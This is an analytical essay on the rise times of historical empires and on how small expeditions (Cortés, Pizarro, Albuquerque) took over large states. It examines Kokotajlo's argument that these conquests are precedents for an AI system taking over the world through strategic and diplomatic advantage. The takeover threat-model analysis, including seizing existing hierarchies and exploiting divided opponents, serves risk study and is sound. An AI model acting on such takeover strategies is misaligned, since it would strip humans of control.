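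Researchers could test the idea of unused knowledge more directly by training a series of increasingly capable models on the same texts. If the models' ability to make new discoveries rose steadily across the series, that would favour Pope's view. A sharp rise at some point would suggest that the texts already contained knowledge that only a sufficiently capable model could use.

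## How fast empires have grown

Empires usually grew because their rulers wanted them to, and most of the growth often took less than a century, whereas humans came to dominate other animals over tens of thousands of years without anyone planning it. The Inca empire grew from 20 to 80 percent of its peak area in about 20 years, and the Mongol empire did so in about 40. Russia, the slowest case on record, took 235 years.

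### How one conquest pays for the next

A state that conquers a province gains its farmland, taxes and soldiers, and can use them to conquer the next one. Bennett (2022), in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, simulated this process for Europe, Asia and North Africa between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Each simulated farming state has many farmers and a small class of warriors who live on the farmers' surplus. It can annex a neighbouring region if it can send 20 percent more warriors there than the state that holds it can. The winner loses 10 percent of the warriors it sends, the loser loses 80 percent, and the defeated warriors who survive in the region join the winner's army.

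Conquest can be much faster than population growth because the winner takes over people who already exist. The populations Bennett describes grow by at most 1.35 percent a year, so they take at least 50 years to double. The Mongols more than doubled the area they ruled in seven years, from 5 million square kilometres in 1215 to 11 million in 1222.

Distance is one limit on conquest. An army far from home needs people to carry its supplies, who also have to eat. If one supplier can support three other people over each 100 kilometres, three-quarters of the army is left to fight after the first 100 kilometres, but only about 6 percent after 1,000. If a supplier can support only one other person, about one in a thousand is left at that distance.

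Rivals are another limit. The Mamluks of Egypt, for example, drove back the Mongols in 1260. Large states also break apart from within. In Bennett's model, the warrior class keeps growing after expansion stops, until its members fight each other over a fixed amount of land and the state splits in two. Provinces can also stop obeying. The Islamic Caliphate, the empire of Muhammad's successors, lost Spain this way in 756 and North Africa by 800.

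The simulation reproduces the number, size and lifespan of large states fairly well. But Bennett chose when and where important inventions such as cavalry appeared, so his model can't explain why they came when they did.

### Measuring empires on old maps

Most of what we know about how fast empires grew comes from Taagepera, who explained his method in *Size and Duration of Empires* (1978). He measured each empire's area on maps in historical atlases, either by tracing its outline with a planimeter or by laying a grid over the map and counting squares. He expected an error of about 10 percent. If a territory became a province gradually, he counted it from the time it began to pay tribute without interruption. If a province broke away gradually, he counted it as lost when its growing independence first became noticeable.

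Taagepera conceded that area is only an indirect sign of power. He chose it because it can be measured from atlases, whereas population is largely a guess for most of history and power is pure guesswork. But area can mislead. The Ottoman empire covered 5.2 million square kilometres at its height in 1683 and the same in 1850, because it had lost rich and populous land in the Balkans but gained nominal control of more of the Sahara. Taagepera's *Size and duration of empires growth-decline curves, 3000 to 600 B.C.* (1978) gives Egypt's area in 1450 BC as 1 million square kilometres, plus or minus 300,000, depending on how much desert and how many brief conquests one includes.

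To keep short-lived conquests from distorting the results, he measured rise times against a "maximum stable size". He plotted each empire's territory against time and lowered a horizontal line from the peak until 5 percent of the area under the curve lay above it. This level is almost the same as the maximum for an empire that stayed near its peak for a long time, but it can be much lower if the peak was brief.

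### The rise times of six empires

Taagepera's 1997 paper contains tables of area by date, from which anyone can estimate a rise time by assuming steady growth between entries. The Mongol empire peaked at 24 million square kilometres in 1309, so it had to grow from 4.8 million (20 percent) to 19.2 million (80 percent). It had 4 million in 1206 and 5 million in 1215, so it reached 4.8 million in about

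1206 + 9 × (4.8 − 4)/(5 − 4) = 1213.2.

It had 18.5 million in 1250 and 20 million in 1260, so it reached 19.2 million in about

1250 + 10 × (19.2 − 18.5)/(20 − 18.5) = 1254.7.

The difference is 41.5 years. The table shows the same calculation for six empires, using the highest recorded area as the peak.

| Empire | Peak area (million km²) | Reached 20 percent | Reached 80 percent | Rise time (years) | Average gain per year (km²) |
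|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inca | 2.0 | 1469 | 1488 | 19 | 63,000 |
| Mongol | 24 | 1213 | 1255 | 42 | 350,000 |
| United States | 9.7 | 1784 | 1848 | 64 | 91,000 |
| Caliphate | 11.1 | 632 | 698 | 66 | 100,000 |
| British | 35.5 | 1789 | 1896 | 107 | 200,000 |
| Russian | 22.8 | 1568 | 1823 | 255 | 53,000 |

For Russia, Taagepera himself gives 235 years, starting in 1555. He had more detailed data than the table contains. Muscovy, the state that became Russia, conquered the Tatar khanate of Kazan in 1552, but assuming steady growth between the table's entries for 1505 and 1584 spreads the resulting jump in territory over eight decades.

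The Incas had the shortest rise time partly because their empire was small. They gained land only slightly faster than Russia did, while the Mongols gained an area about the size of Germany every year. The United States nearly doubled the territory it claimed by buying Louisiana from France in 1803, but it also won a large area from Mexico by war in the 1840s and took much of its land from Native American nations by force.

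Rise time also leaves out the lag before rapid growth, which could be very long. The Inca state may have existed around 1250, when it held perhaps 5,000 square kilometres. It still held only 50,000 in 1438, then grew fortyfold in 90 years. Muscovy started to expand around 1300 and took about 250 years to reach a fifth of Russia's eventual size.

Even with accurate areas, an empire's rise time depends on when we count it as a single state. The Mongol empire remained formally united until 1309, but its western and central Asian parts had governed themselves since about 1260. If we count it as a single state only until 1260, its peak area is 20 million square kilometres and its rise time falls to 32 years.

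Taagepera's method also tends to leave out the fastest rises. The Hsiung-Nu, a nomadic people north of China, reached 9 million square kilometres around 180 BC but stayed at that size for only about twenty years. Napoleon's and Hitler's empires grew and collapsed in about a decade. Taagepera also treats a new regime in roughly the same territory as a continuation of the old state, unless a long gap separates them, so someone who seizes a large state in a few years has no measured rise time. Alexander the Great, for example, counts mainly as a new ruler of the Persian empire.

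### Checks against newer maps

These figures can be tested against *Cliopatria*, a free digital atlas. Bennett, Mutch and colleagues (2025) turned 508 hand-drawn world maps into the borders of more than 1,600 polities since 3400 BC. Researchers from Seshat, a databank of coded information about past societies, helped to build the atlas, and Seshat's *Cliopatria* page now puts the number of polities at over 1,800.

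Bennett and colleagues redrew Taagepera's graph of the largest empires and found no essential difference, except that theirs had more nomadic empires in the Middle Ages. Their area estimates also closely matched Seshat's earlier ones, with the fit explaining nearly 90 percent of the variation. However, this is a weaker test because the two teams overlap.

Cliopatria's rise times match Taagepera's less closely than its peak areas do. In Cliopatria, the Caliphate already held 7.1 million square kilometres in 650 and peaked at 9.9 million in 740. With Taagepera's starting date, the Caliphate's rise time falls from 66 years to about 45. The Mongol empire peaked at 28 million square kilometres and had passed 80 percent of that by 1250, a few years earlier than in Taagepera's table. Russia's rise time is about 220 years, close to his estimate.

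Taagepera and Cliopatria differ most on Britain. Taagepera gives it 23 million square kilometres in 1850, including all of Canada and Australia. In Cliopatria, it has 10.4 million in 1859, or 28 percent of its later peak, and then takes about 45 years to reach 80 percent. The most likely reason for the difference is that Cliopatria's maps show less control over thinly settled land. The British rise therefore took either a century or roughly half that, depending on whether a claim to land such as the Canadian north counts as rule.

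Other corrections matter less than their size suggests, because a correction changes an empire's rise time only if it changes the area by different proportions at different dates, as with Britain. Book and Sword's *A Correction on Lists of Empires* compares Taagepera's figures with revised lists that other researchers published in 2006 and 2009. It finds proposed changes to the areas of at least eleven empires, most of them by around 50 percent. One empire's area tripled and another's fell by six-sevenths. The revised lists don't give the source map for each new number, so nobody can check them.

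Some borders are unknown. Bennett and colleagues compared three digital maps of the Avars, who ruled part of eastern Europe around 600. The maps match across much of modern Hungary and Romania but differ widely in Ukraine and Poland.

### How long empires lasted

Taagepera's median of 130 years above half of peak size comes from 78 polities that had run their full course. He found no trend in it over five thousand years, and only sixteen polities lasted 300 years or more. Empires that grew slowly tended to last longer. If D is the duration and R the rise time, both in years, the average relation is roughly

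D = 25√R.

A polity that took four times as long to rise would thus last about twice as long. But the correlation is weak, and the formula fits several of the best-known empires poorly. The durations below come from the same tables as the rise times.

| Empire | Duration from the formula (years) | Actual duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Inca | 110 | about 50 |
| Mongol | 160 | about 85 |
| Caliphate | 200 | about 185 |
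| British | 260 | about 105 |
| Russian | 385 | 330 by 1995, and continuing |

The Inca empire ended early because the Spanish conquered it. The Mongol empire split among its rulers, and Britain gave up most of its empire after the Second World War. A formula based only on the speed of growth can't predict any of these events. Taagepera also doubted most rise times of twenty years or less, because he might have underestimated them or because the polity had taken over most of an earlier polity.

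Taagepera and the political scientist Miroslav Nemčok give somewhat different figures in a newer book, *Empires* (2024). They divide 98 major empires by era into 20 "Runner" empires (3000 to 600 BC), 66 "Rider" empires (600 BC to AD 1800) and 12 "Engineer" empires since then. The book's chapter *Growth–Decline Patterns and Durations of Empires* gives a typical duration of 180 years for the top empires, but 100 once lesser major states are included. The earlier median of 130 lies between the two, so the typical duration depends on how large a state has to be to count. The chapter puts the median ratio of duration to rise time at 2.5, compared with about 3 in Taagepera's early work. Dividing the typical durations by 2.5 suggests rise times of very roughly 40 to 70 years.

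*On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) defines lifespan differently, counting from an empire's founding to its end, including the periods when it was small, and finds longer lives. The average for 168 empires was 298 years and the median 210. The lifespans fit an exponential distribution, in which an empire's chance of collapse doesn't depend on its age. With an average of 298 years, that chance would be about 28 percent per century. Taagepera had warned that Russia was entering a "perilous phase" because it had outlived the median. If Ciliberti is right, Russia's age is no reason to expect its collapse.

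Ciliberti also estimated a growth rate of about 1.1 percent a year and concluded that the main expansion takes slightly less than a century. By the formula T = 2.77/s, however, 1.1 percent a year corresponds to a rise time of about 250 years. The estimate is a poor guide to individual empires. Ciliberti measured size by the number of modern countries an empire covered, and averaged many empires after stretching or shrinking each life to the same length. If some empires grow quickly early in their lives and others late, the average curve rises gently even though each rise was steep. The average empire in his data also starts at about two-thirds of its maximum size, so the data leave out much of the growth.

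### Three jumps in maximum size

Faster communication and better administration allowed empires to become larger but did not make them last longer. Taagepera identified three jumps in maximum size, around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600.

The first large increase in the size of states came with cities. Once some people specialised in administration, crafts or war, a ruler could control far more than a group of villages. Egypt covered about 250,000 square kilometres when it united. Until shortly before then, no polity is known to have exceeded 10,000. For the next two thousand years, no empire grew beyond about 1.4 million square kilometres. Taagepera attributed this limit to the lack of a safe way to delegate power, since governors who were not closely watched tended to become independent princes. A circular state of 1.3 million square kilometres has a radius of about 650 kilometres. A rider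 without fresh horses covered at most 100 kilometres a day, so central control seems to have faded about a week's ride from the capital.

Persia exceeded this limit in the sixth century BC and reached 5.5 million square kilometres by about 500 BC. It had provincial governors whom the king could remove, and relay stations that sped up messages. China later divided each province's government among three officials who kept watch on one another. Bennett gives war a larger role. After steppe nomads developed effective cavalry, farming states needed larger armies and better organisation to resist them, and this pressure produced larger states on both sides. The two explanations are compatible, since a state that raised a larger army still had to govern the land it conquered.

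One of the corrections affects the date of this jump. Taagepera's list has the Medes, who preceded the Persians in Iran, ruling 3 million square kilometres by 600 BC. As Book and Sword notes, specialists have doubted since the 1980s that the Medes had a vast or centralised empire. If they had no such empire, the jump came about half a century later, under the Persians, and was even more abrupt.

The third jump is less certain. In 1978, Taagepera explained it by the speed of technological change. Earlier conquerors had advanced slowly enough for their victims to copy their weapons and methods, but Europeans developed new technology faster than it spread. Their empires broke up as others caught up. By 1997, he emphasised the magnetic compass and the telegraph. The telegraph may have helped hold later empires together, but it came too late to explain how Spain reached 13.7 million square kilometres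 by 1780. The Mongols had earlier ruled 24 million without either invention. Taagepera's best evidence for a third phase is that many large states now exist at once. If one or two broke up, the others would still keep the world less fragmented than it was in 1500.

Data from Seshat support the general pattern of sudden change. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2021) found long periods of little apparent change interrupted by rapid change, and concluded that the main causes of large-scale change were competition, war and borrowing between polities. *Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) found that polities first grew in scale, then improved their record-keeping and economic systems, and only then grew further. This sequence fits Taagepera's account of the limits on early empires.

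Some of the stasis may reflect missing evidence. Cliopatria shows ancient Egypt's borders as fixed for centuries, but the dataset's creators warn that this may only be because few records survive. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)* adds that Seshat's coverage is uneven and leans towards larger and more complex polities, so it may miss small states that grew quickly and vanished.

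### A single world state by the year 4000?

No empire has ruled the world, but political control has become far more concentrated over five thousand years. Taagepera asked when this trend would leave only one state.

Simply counting states would give Luxembourg the same weight as Russia, so he used the "effective number of polities":

N = A²/ΣAᵢ²,

where A is the total land area and Aᵢ the area of each polity. If four states hold 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land, N is 3, because the land is as concentrated as it would be with three equal states. If one state held everything, N would be 1. The same calculation works for population.

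By area, N fell from very roughly a million before the first states to 24 in 1995, with a low of 9 in 1925. By population, it fell from about a thousand to 15. Taagepera fitted an exponential decline to each, with t as the year AD:

N(area) = 1300e^(−0.0019t)

N(population) = 31e^(−0.0008t)

The area figure halves about every 365 years and reaches 1 around the year 3800, while the population figure halves about every 870 years and reaches 1 around 4300. A single state would hold all the land and all the people, so both figures should reach 1 at the same time. Taagepera also argued that the population figure should be about the square root of the area figure, because large states tend to form where many people live. Curves that meet both conditions reach 1 in 3982.

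He called such extrapolations highly speculative because he had no theory of why the decline should be exponential. Even his better curve, the one for area, misses individual values by up to a factor of ten. It gives 33 for 1925, when the actual figure was 9. Because of this scatter, he thought even a brief world state was very unlikely before about 2600. That date assumes future departures from the trend will be no larger than past ones.

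The population curve is much weaker. The effective number was about 5 around AD 100, when the curve gives 29, and 15 in 1995, when the curve gives 6. Taagepera described the number as essentially stationary since AD 100. A line fitted only to those nineteen centuries would be nearly flat and would give no date for a world state.

He also doubted that states could keep growing as they had. States have now claimed almost all the wasteland that added to the size of earlier record-breaking empires, so a state could set a new record only by taking territory from another state or merging with it.

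Earlier forecasts were bolder. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll gave even odds of a world state by 2200, partly on the assumption that there would always be a state at least as large as the Soviet Union. That assumption failed when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. Taagepera himself projected in 1978 that the three largest states would cover 75 percent of the world's land by the year 3000. The three largest states covered about 53 percent in 1925, but Cliopatria's figures put their share at 27 percent in 2000.

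## How small expeditions conquered large states

The Incas took about 20 years to gain most of their empire's territory. Francisco Pizarro entered the empire in 1532 with 168 Spanish soldiers, captured its ruler that year and took its capital the next. A population of 168 growing at 3.4 percent a year, the highest rate Paul Martin considered for Ice Age hunters, would need more than 300 years to match the empire's roughly ten million inhabitants. Pizarro instead took over an existing state, as Hernán Cortés had done in Mexico a decade earlier.

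### Mexico, 1519–1521

Cortés landed in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, according to *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). Kokotajlo is not a historian and at first relied on Wikipedia, but his figure for Cortés's men is close to other accounts. The University of Texas (2024) says Cortés marched inland with about 600 soldiers and many indigenous people, who were allies or were forced to serve. The Aztec empire had several million subjects, and perhaps 200,000 people lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan.

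Cortés found allies among peoples who resented the Aztecs. The most important was Tlaxcala, an independent state that fought him before joining him. In November 1519 the Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, received Cortés in Tenochtitlan. Cortés soon took him hostage and tried to govern through him.

This arrangement collapsed in 1520. Cortés had exceeded his orders, and the governor of Cuba sent a force about twice the size of his to arrest him. Cortés left some 200 men in the capital, Tenochtitlan, surprised the newcomers on the coast and recruited the survivors. While he was away, the men he had left behind massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. Moctezuma died during the uprising. Around 1 July the Spaniards fought their way out by night, with heavy losses.

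Tlaxcala could then have destroyed them, but its leaders took them in and joined a wider war against Tenochtitlan, while smallpox killed people on both sides. When the final siege began in May 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors. The Aztecs had 80,000 to 300,000 warriors. Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army that took the city in August, 28 months after the landing.

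### Peru, from 1532

Pizarro arrived as the Inca empire was emerging from an epidemic and a civil war between two brothers. The winner, Atahualpa, let the Spaniards approach because they said they came in peace. They ambushed him at Cajamarca in November 1532, killed his retinue and took him hostage. His army withdrew, perhaps to avoid endangering him, and Pizarro gave orders through him for months. The Spaniards executed him in July 1533 and entered the capital, Cuzco, in November with help from Incas who had opposed Atahualpa.

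Andean allies were crucial here too, though nobody recorded their numbers well. A recent book reviewed in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography* (Dyck 2024) describes thousands of Cañari warriors who accompanied a Spanish commander in the north of the empire.

The Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca, who escaped in 1536 and rebelled. His forces wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. By then the Incas had begun to adapt, capturing horses and making Spanish prisoners produce gunpowder. Manco retreated to Vilcabamba, where an Inca state survived until 1572, while the conquistadors fought a civil war among themselves.

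### The Indian Ocean, 1506–1515

In 1506 Afonso de Albuquerque helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro. In 1510 he took Goa, on India's west coast, lost it within months and took it again. Timoji, a local privateer, had urged him to attack and helped him. In 1511 he captured Malacca, which controlled the strait between India and China, with roughly a thousand men, including a few hundred Indian auxiliaries. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did.

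Kokotajlo overstates Afonso's progress when he writes that Afonso had completed the plan by 1513. Afonso's attack on Aden, at the entrance to the Red Sea, failed that year, and without Aden the Portuguese could not close the Red Sea route to other merchants. He secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515.

### Taking the capital and keeping the country

| Region | Start | Main prize taken | Lasting control |
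|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | April 1519 | Tenochtitlan, after 28 months | Fighting across the wider region until about 1550 |
| Peru | 1532 | Cuzco, after about a year | 1572, after 40 years |
| Indian Ocean | 1506 | Goa, Malacca and Hormuz, after 4 to 9 years | Ports and some sea routes only |

The end date for Mexico comes from the historian Matthew Restall, who describes a "Spanish-Mesoamerican War" from 1517 to 1550. *Beyond Cortés and Montezuma* (Huber and Schwaller, 2025) collects studies that treat the conquest as even longer and less complete. One contributor, Stephanie Wood, finds little evidence in Nahuatl texts that speakers of Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, saw themselves as a conquered people.

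Kokotajlo prefers an earlier date. In a follow-up discussion, *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he dates a conquest, like an AI takeover, to the point after which resistance is no longer realistic. By this standard, Peru fell when Manco's rebellion failed, rather than in 1533 or 1572, because the rebellion was probably the last good chance to drive the Spaniards out. It had failed by 1537, about five years after they arrived.

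### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo was answering a view he attributed to Katja Grace and Paul Christiano, among others, that an agent can take over the world only if it has more power than everyone else combined. On this view, the agent must either start as a major power or grow faster than everyone else for a while. Cortés did neither, and he landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan, little information about Mexico and no secure supply line. His own government also tried to arrest him.

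Three commanders from the same corner of Europe succeeded in three different regions within 30 years. This suggests that they shared some advantage, since luck or an exceptional commander could more easily explain a single victory. Technology was part of that advantage. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but the defenders could still kill armoured men, and gunpowder was scarce. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would have conquered Mexico, even though they would have known the country far better.

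Kokotajlo thinks the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands and parts of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had been building forts along the African coast for decades. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before he set out, while the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. The Incas let Pizarro past their defences, came to the meeting unarmed and obeyed Atahualpa after his capture. Kokotajlo concludes that an AI system might be able to take over without godlike technology if it had an advantage over its opponents comparable to the conquistadors'.

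He adds that his case is stronger if the conquistadors had no such edge in skill, because they would have won with even less. That holds only if whatever did help them could also help another small agent, and an epidemic that happens to spare one side might not recur.

The gap in technology may also have been larger than he allows. Horses, metal weapons and disciplined infantry had been used in Europe and Asia since ancient times. A Roman army would have had many of the same advantages in Mexico fifteen centuries earlier, if it could have crossed the ocean. If so, the Spanish victories are weaker evidence of what a modest advantage can achieve, and Afonso, whose enemies had guns and steel, is the more important example.

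### Did disease do the work?

The researcher Matthew Barnett objected that the main cause was disease. Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other infections to which Native Americans had no immunity. He cited an estimate that smallpox killed 60 to 90 percent of the Inca population within a few years. He also pointed to Africa, where people already had some resistance to these diseases. Europeans conquered little of the African interior until the late nineteenth century, although many African states were no better armed than the Incas.

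Kokotajlo replied that Afonso won without help from disease, and that tropical infections might have kept Europeans out of Africa. His main argument was that a state 10,000 times as strong as its invaders would still be 1,000 times as strong after losing 90 percent of its strength, so the invaders' victory would remain almost as surprising.

This assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. Barnett thought a society that loses 90 percent of its people barely functions, because its chain of command breaks down. If it loses 99.9 percent of its effective strength, the ratio drops from 10,000:1 to 10:1, and cavalry and steel could plausibly make up the difference. The dispute is therefore about whether the survivors could still act together.

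In Mexico, the Aztecs could still organize a defense after smallpox struck. The disease arrived in 1520 with the force sent to arrest Cortés, months after he had taken Moctezuma hostage. It killed the next emperor, Cuitláhuac, but the Aztecs chose another, Cuauhtémoc, who held Tenochtitlan through a siege of nearly three months. In Peru, Atahualpa commanded a large army that had just won a civil war, and his subjects obeyed him even when he was a prisoner. Capturing him would have gained Pizarro very little if the chain of command had collapsed.

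Barnett's case is stronger in Peru in another respect, because the civil war there began after the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir died, and many historians blame smallpox for their deaths. The diagnosis isn't certain. According to an article from the Inter-American Institute, early Spanish writers used the word "smallpox" loosely and also applied it to a different illness that struck Pizarro's own troops. But if an epidemic did kill both men, the resulting split in the leadership helped Pizarro more than the fall in population did. Kokotajlo answers that civil wars are common even without epidemics, so another invader could find a similar opening. For a time he limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew that caveat after reading more history.

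Disease may explain what happened after the Spanish victories better than it explains the victories themselves. Smallpox killed Aztecs and the Spaniards' Tlaxcalan allies but few Spaniards, so each epidemic made the Spaniards stronger relative to those allies. Kokotajlo suggested that this might have helped the Spaniards betray them later.

He also tried to test his views by making a prediction before reading the histories of both conquests by the nineteenth-century American William Prescott. He thought it 80 percent likely that he would come to believe Cortés had more than a 10 percent chance of winning without disease. After reading them he did believe this, and thought the chance might be as high as 50 percent. His main reason was that Cortés had ruled Mexico for months before smallpox arrived.

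The test is weak because he judged the result himself and relied on a single old source. Historians have since questioned Prescott's account on this point. Miguel Pastrana Flores, another contributor to Huber and Schwaller's volume, examines Moctezuma's supposed surrender of power to the Spanish king, a story that Cortés constructed and nearly all Spanish accounts repeated. The Spanish held Moctezuma prisoner in his palace, but that did not mean they governed his empire.

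### Who did the conquering

Many historians reject the question of how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of huge empires. Dyck calls it misleading because the Spaniards never did so alone. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that vastly outnumbered Spaniards did not bring down great empires with stunning speed. He sees the conquest as, in many respects, a civil war among indigenous peoples. He now also questions the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often initiated the alliances for their own purposes.

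The myth that a few hundred Spaniards won these conquests alone comes partly from how conquistadors sought rewards. Restall and Fernández-Armesto (2013), in *Los conquistadores*, explain that conquistadors were armed entrepreneurs rather than soldiers of a royal army. To obtain offices and pensions, each had to send the king a "proof of merit", a report of his own services. These reports praised individual feats and barely mentioned the indigenous fighters, who in most campaigns outnumbered the Spaniards and went into battle ahead of them. They also barely mentioned the Africans, enslaved and free, who fought in every company.

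Any calculation that sets 500 Spaniards against an empire of millions is misleading, because with the Spaniards' allies included, the two armies at Tenochtitlan may have been about the same size. This is less of a problem for Kokotajlo's argument, since he had already attributed much of the success to diplomacy. It is still surprising how the smallest partner in the coalition came to rule the others. The Tlaxcalans saw the Spaniards as useful recruits in a war against an old enemy, and in 1521 that may have been a reasonable judgement.

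Some allies recognized too late that the Spanish were a danger to them. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya helped Pedro de Alvarado, one of Cortés's captains, against their rivals in 1524 and then rebelled against him. That rebellion failed, as did a second uprising led by one of their kings in the 1530s.

### European weakness in Asia

Kokotajlo's case depends heavily on Afonso, because Afonso faced well-armed states that had no special vulnerability to European disease. But he captured ports, and the large Asian empires survived. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist Jason Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military superiority before the nineteenth century. He attributes their expansion to naval supremacy, disease in the Americas and deference to strong African and Asian states. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*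 summarises him as saying that Europeans created large land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military skill.

In an earlier article, *Myths of military revolution*, Sharman criticised the theory that wars within Europe had produced new weapons, tactics and states that other peoples couldn't match. The overseas expeditions lacked the large armies that were central to this supposed revolution. Other historians give European methods more credit. Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) argue that the artillery fortress was the one European asset that proved useful everywhere, because it let a small garrison defend what it had taken. But they too contrast the Mughal empire in India with the Incas whom Pizarro conquered.

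Kokotajlo objects that ports count, since Malacca was a state with many more soldiers than Afonso. This is true, and it shows that numbers alone are a poor guide to who will win. But Afonso's advantage was strongest at sea and near the coast. The rulers of large inland empires drew most of their revenue from land and could often tolerate a foreign fort on the coast. Afonso came to dominate certain sea routes by fighting where his rivals had least at stake, which is a much smaller achievement than taking over an empire.

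### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo denies that he chose only successes. He says that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and that there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He also says that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success, but the record of the same decades casts doubt on that claim.

| Leader | Destination and date | Outcome |
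|---|---|---|
| Juan Ponce de León | Florida, 1521 | Died after a battle with the Calusa |
| Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón | Coast of Georgia, 1526 | Disease and attacks destroyed the settlement |
| Pánfilo de Narváez | Florida, 1528 | 300 men landed, of whom four reached Mexico |
| Pedro de Alvarado | Ecuador, 1534–35 | Lost many people in the snow, found rivals already there |
| Hernando de Soto | South-eastern North America, 1539–43 | Died on the journey, survivors left for Mexico |
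| Francisco Vásquez de Coronado | South-western North America, 1540–42 | Found no rich empire and returned |

Most of these cases come from the textbook table *Unsuccessful Attempts to Secure New World Riches*. Cortés had defeated Narváez on the Mexican coast in 1520. According to The American Scholar's *A Long Walk in the New World*, Narváez's pilot missed the intended landing place by about 1,500 miles.

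De Soto is the best test of the argument from experience. He had served with Pizarro and, according to American Heritage, had come home one of the richest men in Spain. He took more than 600 men to North America, over three times as many as Pizarro had at Cajamarca. He knew how to kidnap a ruler and tried it repeatedly, but he found many separate chiefdoms, and holding one chief gave him no authority over the next chiefdom.

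Even successful expeditions could come close to disaster. Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada set out in 1536 for the highlands of what is now Colombia with about 800 Spaniards. Restall and Fernández-Armesto report that 197 survived the journey. The survivors lived among the Muisca for two years, played the chiefs off against each other and collected a fortune in gold and emeralds without losing a man in battle. Three decades later, Quesada led another expedition in which nearly 500 Spaniards and 1,500 indigenous people died, and he ended his life in debt.

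To calculate a fair success rate, historians would need a list of attempts that includes obscure ones as well as famous ones. They could start with royal licences. *El sistema de capitulaciones en el descubrimiento y conquista del Nuevo Mundo* (Diego Fernández Sotelo, 1989) explains that the Crown could not afford such ventures, so it contracted with private leaders. *Las Ordenanzas de 1573, sus antecedentes y consecuencias* (Del Vas Mingo) describes these contracts as the legal instrument of settlement policy until 1573. Licences alone would miss unauthorised conquests, including that of Cortés. Historians would have to add those from other records, where failed attempts are harder to find because they left fewer traces.

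Researchers would also have to define success before looking at the results. Quesada's first expedition, for example, would count as a success if judged by the gold it took, but not by how many of its men survived. The attempts also weren't independent, because Pizarro copied Cortés, and news of each success drew more people into hopeless ventures.

The success rate also depends on whether we count expeditions or targets. Both of the great American empires fell to small expeditions, but that is a sample of only two. If we add the great Asian states that Iberian ships could reach, the rate drops sharply, because the Ottoman, Safavid, Mughal and Ming empires all survived these encounters. In 1521, the year Tenochtitlan fell, a Chinese fleet drove Portuguese ships away from the mouth of the Pearl River.

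### Taking over a hierarchy

The quick conquests happened where invaders could use a chain of command that others had built. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick list centralised indigenous government among the standard explanations for Spanish success. Inca subjects already owed labour to officials who answered to Cuzco. Whoever controlled the top of this hierarchy could redirect that labour without persuading each village, so an empire that had taken decades to build could change hands in a year.

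Seizing the ruler worked only while people continued to obey him. In Peru they did so for months. In Mexico they stopped obeying Moctezuma, and Cortés could no longer use him. Cortés eventually won by joining the empire's enemies and discontented subjects in a war that they had their own reasons to fight. Afterwards, the Spaniards left many local lords in place to govern and collect tribute, so they needed far fewer people than if they had run the country themselves.

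Both methods require a divided opponent. The Spaniards were divided too, but Cortés could recruit the men sent to arrest him, because they had no other backers nearby and he could offer them a share of the spoils. The losing side in an indigenous quarrel, however, could offer the Spaniards an army. The Spaniards could also get ships and reinforcements from overseas, which no local faction could cut off permanently. This gave them time to recover from defeats like the one in July 1520.

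Speed mattered because surprise helped the invaders less as the defenders adapted. The Aztecs learned to cope with some Spanish tactics but never mastered the use of pikes, which Kokotajlo thinks were their best hope of stopping cavalry. The Incas won several battles once they learned to trap horsemen in narrow valleys. An invader with a modest advantage had to reach the centre of the state, or win over enough of the state's enemies, before the defenders learned to fight back.

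The same invaders with the same weapons advanced slowly where there was no political centre to capture. After Tenochtitlan fell, the Spaniards turned to the Maya of Yucatán and Guatemala and the Chichimec peoples of northern Mexico, according to the World History Encyclopedia. The Maya lived in many rival states, so the Spaniards found allies easily but had to defeat or win over each state in turn. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697.

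## How faster economic growth shifts power between countries

Britain is the best-known case of a country that gained power mainly by growing faster than others. In 1841, British warships fought their way up the Pearl River to Canton, three centuries after China had kept the Portuguese out of the river. By then Britain had become the first industrial economy, though it never produced close to half of the world's output.

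### Britain's share of world output

The usual figures come from the Maddison Project, which continues the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per person. *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (Bolt and van Zanden, 2024) describes the current release, which compares countries at 1990 price levels, as Maddison did, with corrections for recent decades and for the United States. The table shows output per person from the preceding release, which Bolt and van Zanden built in the same way, multiplied by Maddison's population figures.

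| Share of world output | 1820 | 1870 | 1950 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 5.7% | 9.6% | 6.6% | 3% |
| China | 33% | 18% | 5% | 10% |
| United States | 2% | 10% | 27% | 21% |

Older estimates put Britain's share of world output at about 3 percent in 1700, so it roughly tripled by 1870. China's economy was still nearly twice as large as Britain's. India, which Britain ruled, produced another 11 percent, so Britain controlled about a fifth of world output.

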